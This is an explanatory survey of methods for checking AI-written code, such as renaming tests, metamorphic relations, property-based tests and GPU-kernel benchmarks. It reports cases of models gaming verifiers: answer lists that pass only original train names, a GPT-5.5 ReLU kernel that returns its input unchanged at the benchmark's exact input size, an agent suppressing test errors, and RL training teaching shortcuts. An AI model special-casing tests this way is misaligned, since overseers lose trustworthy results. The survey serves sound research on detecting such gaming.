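Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks the same answer again after renaming every train and car. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but a red car stays red. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it uses the old train names. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. In metamorphic terms, the original puzzle is the source input, the renamed puzzle is the follow-up input, and the relation is that corresponding trains get the same label.

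Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved only if the answer also passes after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Solved in the hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
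| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 2% and 0% |
| Eight models listed as not trained against verifiers | 0 | 0% to 14% |

(The paper's text gives 84 for GPT-5 mini at high effort, but its counts by tier add up to 83.)

Counting shortcuts as solutions can change how models rank. In the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano solved 3% of the 250 puzzles and took a shortcut on another 184. A verifier that checked only the original labels would have given it about 77%, ahead of GPT-5 at about 50%.

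Some shortcuts were less obvious than a plain list. GPT-5 once wrote an answer in the form of a general rule, but its conditions named individual cars one by one. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may push models to hide what they are doing. A simpler possible explanation is that the instructions asked for a rule and the model wrote something that looked like one.

Most shortcuts came on the harder puzzles, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it reasoned for longer. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go partly into finding shortcuts. But GPT-5 mini also solved more puzzles without a shortcut, from about 550 at low effort to 680 at medium and 800 at high. Among the puzzles it did not solve, the share where it took a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to about 10% at medium and about 40% at high.

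All the models that took shortcuts had been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of each answer decides the reward, although Helff and colleagues only presume this about OpenAI's models. None of the eight models without this training took shortcuts. The OLMo results weaken this comparison, because two of the three OLMo models had the training and took no shortcuts, and the third, which had more of it, took only 13. Three of the eight models without the training also wrote valid logic in only about half of their answers, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut.

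A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles, changing only the verifier that set the reward. One copy earned reward for labelling the original trains correctly, and the other for labelling the renamed trains correctly. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took about two days on 64 processors.

The two verifiers gave the first copy similar scores until about step 250. After that, its score on the original trains kept rising while its score on the renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The second copy's two scores stayed nearly equal throughout. The weaker verifier was therefore enough to teach this model to take shortcuts, and renaming the trains removed the incentive. These results come from one run of each kind with a small model.

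All of this evidence comes from one kind of logic puzzle, in which the names carry no meaning. A value such as the year 2024 can't be renamed without changing its meaning. But many programs take inputs with arbitrary names, and renaming the variables in the visible tests would probably have exposed the lookup table that stood in for a C compiler in SpecBench. Renaming also misses some overfitted rules. A rule that described each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars would pass both checks, because the cars' colours and lengths don't change, but it could easily fail on new trains.

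### When satisfying a relation means that a program is nearly right

For some functions, mathematicians have proved that a program which satisfies a relation on most random inputs must be close to a function that always satisfies it. The standard example is the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld linearity test, from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994). It applies to functions that should obey

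f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

such as multiplication by 5. To keep every sum in range, suppose that the numbers wrap around at some limit, like the hours on a clock. The tester repeatedly draws x and y at random and checks the equation.

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, describe the problem with two quantities. Err(f) is the probability that a random pair breaks the equation. Dist(f) is the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function, meaning the nearest function that never breaks it. A classic result is that

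if Err(f) < 2/9, then Dist(f) ≤ 2 · Err(f)

The factor of 2 comes from a majority vote. For a fixed x, each y gives one vote, f(x+y) − f(y), for what f(x) should be. Let g(x) be the value with the most votes. If f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the votes disagree with f(x), and each of those votes comes from a pair (x, y) that breaks the equation. So the fraction of inputs where f and g differ is at most twice the fraction of pairs that break the equation. The rest of the proof shows that g is exactly linear whenever fewer than 2/9 of the pairs break the equation.

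This gives a statistical guarantee based on the number of tests passed. If f differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs, then more than 0.5% of random pairs break the equation, so the chance that 920 pairs in a row pass is below 1%.

The 2/9 limit is real, as shown by a function that divides by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number. It breaks the equation in only 2 cases out of 9, when both inputs leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Yet the function equals x/3 only for multiples of 3.

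The guarantee is only that the program is close to some linear function, which might be the wrong one. A program that multiplies by 3 instead of 5 satisfies the equation everywhere, and so does one that always returns zero. But a linear function on these numbers is completely determined by its value at 1, so the tester needs only one known answer to identify it, compared with 400 for the 400-year rule. If the program might special-case the input 1, the tester can instead compute f(1+y) − f(y) for several random values of y.

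The theory also explains why random sources rarely catch program C. Testing with them measures how far a program is from the nearest function that satisfies the relation, which may not be the correct function. C is wrong on nearly a quarter of all years, but it differs on only one year from the function that always returns no, which also satisfies the relation.

The choice of follow-up input also matters. Suppose a leap-year program is right up to the year 5000 and gives the opposite answer for every later year. Comparing y with y+400 exposes the fault only if y is between 4601 and 5000, about 4% of the possible values. If the tester instead compares two random years that differ by any multiple of 400, about half of the pairs expose it. Computer scientists call a rule robust if any function that obeys it on most inputs must be close to one that always obeys it. *Robust Characterizations of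 Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996) establishes such rules for polynomials. For most of the software that coding agents write, nobody has such a theorem, so testers must rely on experiments.

### How many relations are enough

The main experiment on this question comes from *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014). Students wrote relations for five Java programs, including one that multiplies matrices and one that packs items into knapsacks. They had no testing experience and got three hours of training, then worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program. Together they produced 99 different valid relations.

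Liu and colleagues made 4,733 mutants of the programs and compared three ways of finding the faults with about 1,000 test inputs each. One noticed only crashes, one compared every output with that of the correct program, and one checked the relations. They measured how much of the distance between the first two the relations covered:

(faults found with relations − faults found from crashes) / (faults found with the correct program − faults found from crashes)

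A result of 0 means the relations were no better than waiting for a crash, and 1 means they were as good as having the correct program. Of the 99 relations, 19 reached at least 0.9 alone and 14 stayed below 0.1. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations together reached 0.9, depending on the program. All of a program's relations together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores above 1 are possible because the follow-up inputs sometimes exposed faults that the random inputs missed.

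The relations also found three real faults in the original code. In the matrix program, one line set the wrong element of an array to 1, and 17 of the 22 relations exposed it.

Relations of different kinds worked better together than similar ones. Four experienced testers grouped the relations by similarity, and choosing each relation from a different group found more faults on average than choosing at random, though not for every program. For the leap-year function, adding a rule about y+800 to the 400-year rule would catch nothing new, but the rule about four century years catches D.

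Three to six relations would probably not be enough against test-gaming. Every mutant in the experiment was a correct program with one small fault. Liu and colleagues explain their result with the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that a faulty program is close to a correct one. A program that computes a slightly wrong polynomial, for instance, agrees with the right polynomial on only a few inputs, so a few checks will probably expose it. A program that returns stored answers or ignores its input isn't close to a correct one, and the experiment included no such programs.

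### Relations that no correct program can break

A mistaken relation causes correct code to be rejected. About a tenth of the relations that Liu and colleagues' students proposed were invalid, and the researchers had to remove them. Language models make such mistakes too. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote 3,475 relations for existing software libraries, and the researchers checked them manually and found only 77.3% applicable.

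In some fields, people can prove that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) does this for programs that turn a written planning problem into an optimisation model, which consists of a quantity to maximise or minimise and a set of constraints. If a company wants to minimise its costs, relaxing a constraint can't make the best plan more expensive, because the old plan is still allowed. So if raising a budget from 200 to 401 increases the minimum cost from 3,540 to 3,890, the model must be wrong.

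Under other relations in their set, reducing an essential capacity to zero must make the problem impossible to solve, and making an activity extremely expensive must give the same result as removing it. If two products play the same role in the problem, swapping all their numbers must leave the best value unchanged.

None of these tests flagged any of the 326 correct models. An earlier method flags a model if an extreme change to a limit moves the result by less than 5%, and it wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same models. A limit often has no effect because another one is stricter, so changing it may not change a correct model's result. Li and Hai prove that no choice of threshold fixes this without making the test useless.

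They then planted errors in the correct models. For the middle column of the table, the tests could use a correct description of the problem's structure to determine which relations applied. For the last column, they could use only the faulty model and the stated role of each number.

| Planted error | Detected with the correct structure | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
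| Constraint points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Fixed number in place of a limit | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Fixed number in place of another input | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Superfluous constraint added | 0% | 0% |

Across all error types, detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2% without the correct structure. Li and Hai had predicted the zeros. Doubling the whole objective is harmless because the best plan stays the same. An unnecessary constraint can't be detected if it never affects any of the inputs tried. When a constraint is missing, nothing in the faulty model shows that it should have been there.

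The fixed numbers are the closest to special-casing, because the model returns the right result for the original problem but ignores changes to one of its inputs. The rule that relaxing a limit can't make the result worse doesn't catch this, because a model that ignores the limit returns the same result. The function that always returns "no" passes the 400-year rule for the same reason. To catch a program that ignores its input, a relation must require the output to change, as the one that sets a capacity to zero does.

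Relations also caught errors that an ordinary test would have accepted. With numbers multiplied by 10 and the two kinds of error that no relation detects left out, 1,321 of the remaining faulty models (23.8%) still gave the right optimal value on the original problem. A test comparing that value with the expected one would pass all of them. The relations exposed 40.4% of these models without using the expected value.

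The proof that the method raises no false alarms holds only if whoever applies the relation has understood the problem. When Li and Hai applied the method to newly generated models, a language model had to extract the role of each number from the text. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of 562 models that had the right optimal value. Li and Hai had a language model review all 155, then had humans check the important and doubtful cases. They attributed 76.8% of the flags to mistakes in extracting the roles. The other 36 models were all defective, despite having the right optimal value.

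### Rewording the task

Some researchers apply the word "metamorphic" to changes in the agent's instructions. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025), Akhond and Uddin have a language model reword a programming task in several ways, for example by paraphrasing it or breaking it into steps, and write code from the new versions. One task asked for a set of strings with no duplicates. Given the original wording, the model wrote a function that returned a list and failed the tests, but given a reworded version, it wrote one that returned a set and passed. Akhond and Uddin report that their system improved accuracy by up to 17%.

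Rewording the task may produce better programs, but it doesn't check a finished one. A check of the 400-year rule runs one program on two inputs, while rewording the task produces two programs. If the two programs give different answers for the same year, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they agree, they may share a fault. An agent that can see the leap-year tests could write program B under any wording, because the tests stay the same.

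Isomorphic Perturbation Testing changes the names in the puzzle after the model has given its only answer. The second check applies that answer to the renamed trains, so it tests the rule the model wrote. Rewording the puzzle and asking again would instead test whether the model would give the same rule.

Rewording also makes it harder to tell whether a disagreement is an error, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. On average, 18% of the tests failed. Of the 937 failures examined by hand, only about 62% were real errors by the model. In the rest, the rewording had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable.

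## Property-based testing: checking rules on generated inputs

The 400-year rule exposes program C only if one of the two years is 2024, and a tester who picks a few years by hand can easily miss it. In property-based testing, the tester instead writes a generator, which is code that draws inputs, and a property, which is a rule for correct outputs. A library then checks the property on many generated inputs. A metamorphic relation is one kind of property. Others concern a single output, such as the rule that an absolute value is never negative. Glock and colleagues point out that a test for the absolute value of 0 still passes if the function turns every positive number negative, a fault that any positive input would reveal.

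The method became popular with QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes introduced in 2000 as a library for the programming language Haskell. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the QuickCheck paper is the most cited in its conference's history, with twice as many citations as the next. The best-known library for Python is Hypothesis. In April 2026 the Hypothesis project released a collection of 28,928 property-based tests from 1,529 code repositories. Most developers still don't use the method. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 30,000 Python developers in which 4% mentioned Hypothesis and 53% mentioned pytest, a tool for ordinary tests.

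### From a rule to a failing input

The 400-year rule takes three lines in Hypothesis, where `leap` is the function under test:

```python
@given(st.integers(1, 10000))
def test_400_year_rule(y):
    assert leap(y) == leap(y + 400)
```

The first line is the generator, which draws whole numbers from 1 to 10,000. Hypothesis runs the test on 100 of them by default, and the test fails if any breaks the rule.

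After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails, a process called shrinking. De Oliveira and colleagues demonstrate it with an addition function that subtracts y from x whenever x is above 10,000. The property they test is that swapping the two numbers does not change the result. The first failing pair could be any two large numbers, but Hypothesis reports x = 10,001 and y = 1. No smaller x fails when y is 1, which points the developer to the faulty condition.

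Many functions accept only some inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, therefore write a property of a function f as

for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where pre(x) means that x is a valid input and P is the rule. A binary search, for instance, works only on sorted lists. A generator could draw any list and discard the unsorted ones, but seven different numbers in random order are sorted only once in 5,040 tries. Sorting each list before the search is much better.

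More complicated inputs may have no such easy fix. Keles and colleagues call discarding invalid inputs hopeless for cases such as C programs that must avoid all undefined behaviour, and they note that a good generator for such inputs can itself be a research result. Ordinary developers also struggle with generators. More than a third of the 213 Stack Overflow questions that de Oliveira and colleagues studied were about generating data.

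A property can also be too weak. If the only rule for a sorting function is that its output must be in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses repeated numbers. To catch it, the tester has to add a second rule that the output must contain exactly the same elements as the input, including repeats.

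The most common kind of property avoids this problem by comparing the program with a trusted implementation. It accounted for 30% of the 367 real tests that de Oliveira and colleagues classified. For a coding agent's program, the trusted implementation would be a reference solution, if one exists.

### How many draws are enough

Suppose that a fraction p of draws exposes a fault. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is

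(1 − p)ⁿ

If the generator draws years evenly from 1 to 10,000, only 1624 and 2024 expose program C under the 400-year rule, so p is 0.0002. A run of 100 draws then has about a 2% chance of catching C, and a 95% chance takes about 15,000 draws. Trying all 10,000 years once would take fewer tests, because random draws repeat some years and miss others.

The same formula shows how much a pass is worth. Setting the probability of missing the fault to 5% and solving for p gives

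p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n independently generated inputs pass, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that one input exposes the fault, is about 3/n. If p were above the bound, n inputs would have exposed the fault more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3% after 100 passes and 0.3% after 1,000.

The bound limits how often the program breaks the rule, not how often it gives a wrong answer. D never breaks the 400-year rule, so even a million passes would not reveal its fault.

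The bound also depends on the generator, and most libraries don't draw evenly. The Java library jqwik, for example, mixes chosen edge cases with its random draws (Bauer, Glock and Pinzger, *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, 2026). A tester who suspects special-casing can likewise mix in inputs from the visible tests. If one draw in ten is one of the three tested years, about 3.3% of draws expose C, and 100 draws catch it about 97% of the time.

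### Choosing a better rule

Any 400 consecutive years include 100 multiples of 4. Four of these are century years, and one of the four is a multiple of 400, so there are 100 − 4 + 1 = 97 leap years. A tester can use this as a property by picking a random starting year and counting the leap years in the 400 years that begin there. D counts 96, C counts one or none, and B crashes, so all three fail whatever the starting year.

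The table compares this property with two others, using draws from 1 to 10,000.

| Rule | Draws that expose C | Chance that 100 draws catch C | Draws that expose D | Chance that 100 draws catch D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for y and y+400 | 0.02% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same answer as the reference solution | 24% | over 99.9% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 97 leap years in any 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

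Each draw for the last rule calls the function 400 times, so comparing by draws makes that rule look more efficient than it is. But 400 calls spent on random comparisons with the reference solution would still catch D only 63% of the time. The previous section's rule about four consecutive century years catches C and D with just four calls, but it accepts the program `y%400==0`. The 97-year rule rejects that program because it finds only one leap year in 400 years.

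The 97-year rule is also better at finding isolated mistakes. Suppose a program is right about every year except 4000. Under the 400-year rule, only two of the 10,000 possible draws, 3600 and 4000, expose the mistake, so 100 draws have a 2% chance of finding it. Under the 97-year rule, 400 of the 10,000 starting years expose it, so 100 draws have a 98% chance.

The new rule implies the old one. Moving the starting year from y to y+1 drops year y from the count and adds year y+400, so if the count is 97 both times, the function must give the same answer for those two years. Roughly 2^315 different behaviours on the years 1 to 10,000 still satisfy the 97-year rule, compared with 2^400 for the 400-year rule. A version of program A that gives every answer a year early satisfies the 97-year rule, but the ordinary test for 2024 rejects it.

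### What property tests find in real projects

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) used mutation testing to evaluate the test suites of 40 projects that use Hypothesis. The average property test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test (a test of a small piece of code, usually with fixed inputs).

In total, however, the unit tests found far more mutants. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports that, of the 1,610 mutants detected in the study, unit tests found 1,365 and property tests found 467. Unit tests found more in 32 of the 40 projects, and property tests found more in six. The two results are compatible if the projects have many more unit tests than property tests. The property tests were still useful, since they caught 245 mutants that every unit test missed.

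The 50-fold advantage is also smaller when measured per run of the program, because Hypothesis runs each property test on 100 inputs by default. The advantage matters most when people have to write the tests by hand and computing time is plentiful, though a property usually takes more thought to write than a single example.

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs. Of the mutants that property tests found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs and, according to Canedo, 96% within 350, so running the same properties for longer would have found few more. A mutant that fails within 20 inputs usually fails on a sizeable share of all inputs, unlike program C under the 400-year rule.

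Simple tests that look for exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), check types or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. This may be because small random edits often make a program crash or return the wrong kind of value. An agent's program is less likely to fail that way after it has passed a test suite. C never crashes and always returns yes or no, so only a rule about the calendar can expose it.

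Canedo's own study is less favourable to property tests. It covers an air traffic control simulator with 12 suites of property tests, all by one author. Of 366 mutants, the property tests killed only three that the hand-written tests had missed, while the hand-written tests killed 64 that the property tests had missed. The property tests were still 6 to 33 times as efficient per test.

### Language models that write properties

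Somebody has to think of the properties, and simple tools are little help. One such tool, Hypothesis's Ghostwriter, fills in templates for common kinds of property. De Oliveira and colleagues tried it on 203 real tests of kinds it should support, and it could fully generate only 37.

Language models can take properties from documentation instead. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) scored such tests by altering a function's output to break a documented property, then checking whether the test failed. With the best model of the time, only 41% of the tests ran without error and passed on the real code, and they captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

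In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) got further with an agent that could run its own tests. The team, from Anthropic and two partner institutions, used Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read a Python module and its documentation, proposed properties that the code was supposed to have, and wrote them as Hypothesis tests. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the program or the test was at fault, then reported a bug or revised the test.

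Across 100 popular packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. They drew the 50 from the four-fifths of reports that Claude had scored highest, so the rate for all 984 is probably somewhat lower. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases. Reports with full marks were more often valid (18 of 21).

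One of the real bugs was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although that distribution has only positive values. Another bug was in a function that was supposed to split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks but returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent caught this one by checking that the chunks added up to the original. Like checking that the Wald numbers were positive, this didn't require anyone to work out an expected output.

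The agent's mistakes show how a reasonable property can be wrong. It tested whether a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it doesn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar, whose dates differ from those of the modern calendar. The rule that every 400 years contain 97 leap years would similarly fail on a leap-year function for the Julian calendar, which has 100.

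A property test can also pass without checking anything. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Anthropic's account of the project, one of the agent's tests passed at first only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed and removed the wrapper, and the test then exposed a bug.

Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on ten large programs that included the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three. The other 68 were still unanswered, and some of those may be mistaken. In 78% of its tests, the agent took the property from the documentation. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which a tool that only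 detects crashes would have missed.

### How many planted bugs the models find

Counting valid reports doesn't show how many bugs the agent missed. PBT-Bench measures this with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. Jing and colleagues chose bugs that break a documented rule but that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. The model gets the documentation and the faulty library. A bug counts as found if one of the model's tests fails on the faulty version and passes once the bug is fixed.

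Each model worked under two sets of instructions, one to write Hypothesis tests covering the documentation and the other only to write a test that fails.

| Model | Bugs found when told to write property tests | Bugs found with open instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% |
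| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% |

Opus 4.8 did badly with open-ended instructions because it usually stopped after finding one bug. A shorter prompt that required Hypothesis and asked for full coverage of the documentation raised its score to about 81%, so it didn't need to be taught what a property is. Two weaker models did slightly worse when told to write property tests. None of these models is among the strongest available now, and the bugs were chosen to suit the method, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary software.

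Jing and colleagues also examined samples of the failures. With open instructions, 59% came from tests that expected the wrong result. With property tests, 62% came from generators that left out the inputs that trigger the bug. In half of those cases the range was too narrow, and in the other half the model had told Hypothesis to discard those inputs. A model may do this to exclude inputs it considers invalid, and the test then passes because the bug is never triggered.

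### How often the properties are wrong

A wrong property wastes a reviewer's time in a bug hunt, but it causes a false rejection when it decides whether an agent's work is accepted. For 43 of 190 Java methods, *PROGRESS* (2026), a tool that generates properties from a program's intended behaviour, produced at least one property that failed on the unmodified program. The tool discarded those properties. This is sensible if the existing program is known to be good, but a grader who did the same with an agent's program would discard the evidence against that program.

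In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested directly for false rejection. They gave four coding agents 291 requirements from real Python projects, each with a reference program, and asked for checks that would work on any program. A set of checks counted as faithful if it rejected a program that broke the requirement and accepted both the correct program and valid alternatives. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. The agents' checks caught the faulty program for 11 to 22 percentage points more of the requirements, but some of those checks also rejected behaviour that the requirement allowed.

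The agents tended to copy the reference program instead of following the written requirement. When Zhong and colleagues gave them a reference program that broke the requirement, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

Some tools derive properties from the code on purpose. Bauer and colleagues' tool works out every path it can through a Java method and turns each path into a property. On a benchmark of numerical methods, its tests averaged a mutation score of 63.8%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary generated tests. On 11 real projects, it could produce working properties for only 2.8% of the methods, and its tests scored slightly lower on average than the ordinary ones. Such properties are meant to reveal later changes in behaviour. If applied to program C, this approach would produce the rule that the answer is "no" for every year except 2024, and C would pass.

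The same mistake can be much harder to spot in a handwritten property. Suppose a tester doesn't remember that the correct count is 97. The test instead uses the agent's own function to count the leap years from 1 to 400, then checks that other 400-year periods have the same count. D counts 96 each time, so it passes no matter how many starting years the test tries.

Canedo found this fault in the simulator's tests. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped loop whose width depends on their speed, and a property checked that the width was within 6% of the expected value. One mutant lowered the speed and made the loop 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same function at the same wrong speed. After Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the property tests killed eight more of the 46 mutants in that part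 of the code, with no additional inputs.

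## A worked case: random inputs and tolerances in GPU kernel benchmarks

A test on generated inputs can miss a fault because the generator never draws an input that triggers it, or because the check allows too much error. Both happen with GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations in parallel on graphics processors. Kernels perform most of the computation in training and running AI models. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so developers want language models to write faster ones.

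*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks. In each task, the model receives a reference program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster program that does the same thing. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed size and compares the outputs.

The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. A parallel kernel often adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch, so a correct kernel can give slightly different results. In the benchmark's original setting, a kernel's output c passes against the reference output r if

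|c − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

If r is 5, for example, anything from 4.94 to 5.06 passes.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to test with five random inputs after comparing 5 inputs with 100 on a set of 100 generated kernels. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, didn't compile or returned outputs of the wrong shape. More random inputs of the same kind therefore rarely change the verdict, but the 50 kernels that passed may still be incorrect.

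### Measuring what the check misses

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing to find out in *Measuring the Checker*. Many of the PyTorch references call closed-source libraries that the researchers couldn't modify, so they first had a language model write correct kernels for 188 of the tasks. They applied 124 mutation rules to these kernels and got 10,303 mutants. They discarded 2,050 that didn't compile, duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original. Of the rest, they counted only the 7,384 for which they found an input that the correct kernel passes and the mutant fails.

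The official check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 mutants, or 16.9%. On half of the tasks it missed less than about 10%, but on the worst tasks it missed between 40% and 73%. The miss rate also varied widely by type of fault.

| Type of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | adds instead of subtracting |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | swaps rows and columns |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | picks the last of several equal maximums, not the first |
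| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | leaves out the last few elements |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% | doesn't wait for other threads to finish |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | rounds results to 16 bits |

Boundary faults often go undetected because the input sizes are fixed. A kernel splits its work into blocks of, say, 256 elements, so 1,000 elements need four blocks. A faulty kernel that rounds the number of blocks down uses three and never processes the last 232 elements. With 1,024 elements, there is nothing to round, so the fault has no effect. Most of the official sizes divide evenly in this way.

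The figure for precision faults comes largely from one rule, which rounds each result to 16 bits before storing it. This rule produced 183 of the 271 precision mutants, and the check missed 169 of those 183. For ordinary values, the rounding changes a result by at most about 0.05%, far less than the tolerance allows. The check missed about half of the other 88 precision mutants.

The overall 16.9% depends on the mix of mutants, nearly half of which have arithmetic faults. If each type counted equally, the average would be about 28%. Nobody knows which mix best matches the mistakes that models make. Du and colleagues had a model write 60 optimised kernels and found only three wrong, too few to show which mix is most realistic.

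### Two blind spots

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One task applies it to lists of 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 2.5 millionths. Because the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, no share can exceed about 7 millionths. The tolerance is 0.01, so a kernel that returns zero for every share passes.

The problem is smaller for shorter lists, because each share is larger. With 64 numbers, the check still accepts errors of up to 39%, but it rejects an output of all zeros. METR had already noticed the weakness in 2025 and removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later enlarged many tasks to make the timings more reliable, but for softmax, a longer list makes the weakness worse.

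The other example is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its official inputs contain no negative numbers. A mutant that skips the ReLU and returns its input gives exactly the right output on them, so even a tolerance of zero wouldn't expose it.

Drawing more inputs from the same range can't expose either fault, because no input in that range triggers it. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 838 kernels released by other projects. Five random inputs flagged 177 of the kernels, and 32 random inputs flagged 179. When the 32 inputs were drawn from eight distributions, they flagged 289, and 32 boundary inputs, such as zeros and extreme values, flagged 309.

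One flagged ReLU kernel returned the right output but also overwrote its input, which makes no difference unless the input contains negative numbers. Overwriting them could break a larger program that needs the original values later.

### Kernels that exploit the inputs

GPT-5.5 has written a kernel that uses the ReLU blind spot. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write kernels for the benchmark. The prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, so the models could see the inputs' size and range. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel checks whether the input measures 4,096 by 393,216, as it does in the benchmark. If so, it returns the input unchanged, and for any other size it runs a proper ReLU. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported speedup of 374 times.

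Testing this kernel on inputs of other sizes would not expose the shortcut, because the kernel runs a proper ReLU at those sizes. The tester has to keep the size and change the values. Zhang and colleagues test every kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the shortcut, which returns negative numbers where the answer should be 0. A metamorphic relation would also expose it, without a reference implementation, since relu(x) − relu(−x) must equal x and the shortcut gives 2x.

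On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs but failed on another version of them. Some of these failures look like honest mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. Its results were accurate for inputs between 0 and 1 but off by as much as 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

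Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under their protocol, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop comes from comparing them with a faster setting of PyTorch, not from the new tests. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster setting lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

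Two language models then read the code of the 453 kernels that passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and after a manual review Zhang and colleagues classified four as genuine hacks:

- One kernel matches predictions with the wrong targets. The task asks only for an average over about a billion random entries, so the result is nearly the same.
- Another calculates running products and stops once the product reaches 0, leaving the remaining outputs at 0.
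- The third multiplies by a constant instead of computing a normalising factor, which is right unless one of the groups in the data is empty.
- The last starts a recurrent network from zeros instead of random values, whose effect fades over 512 steps.

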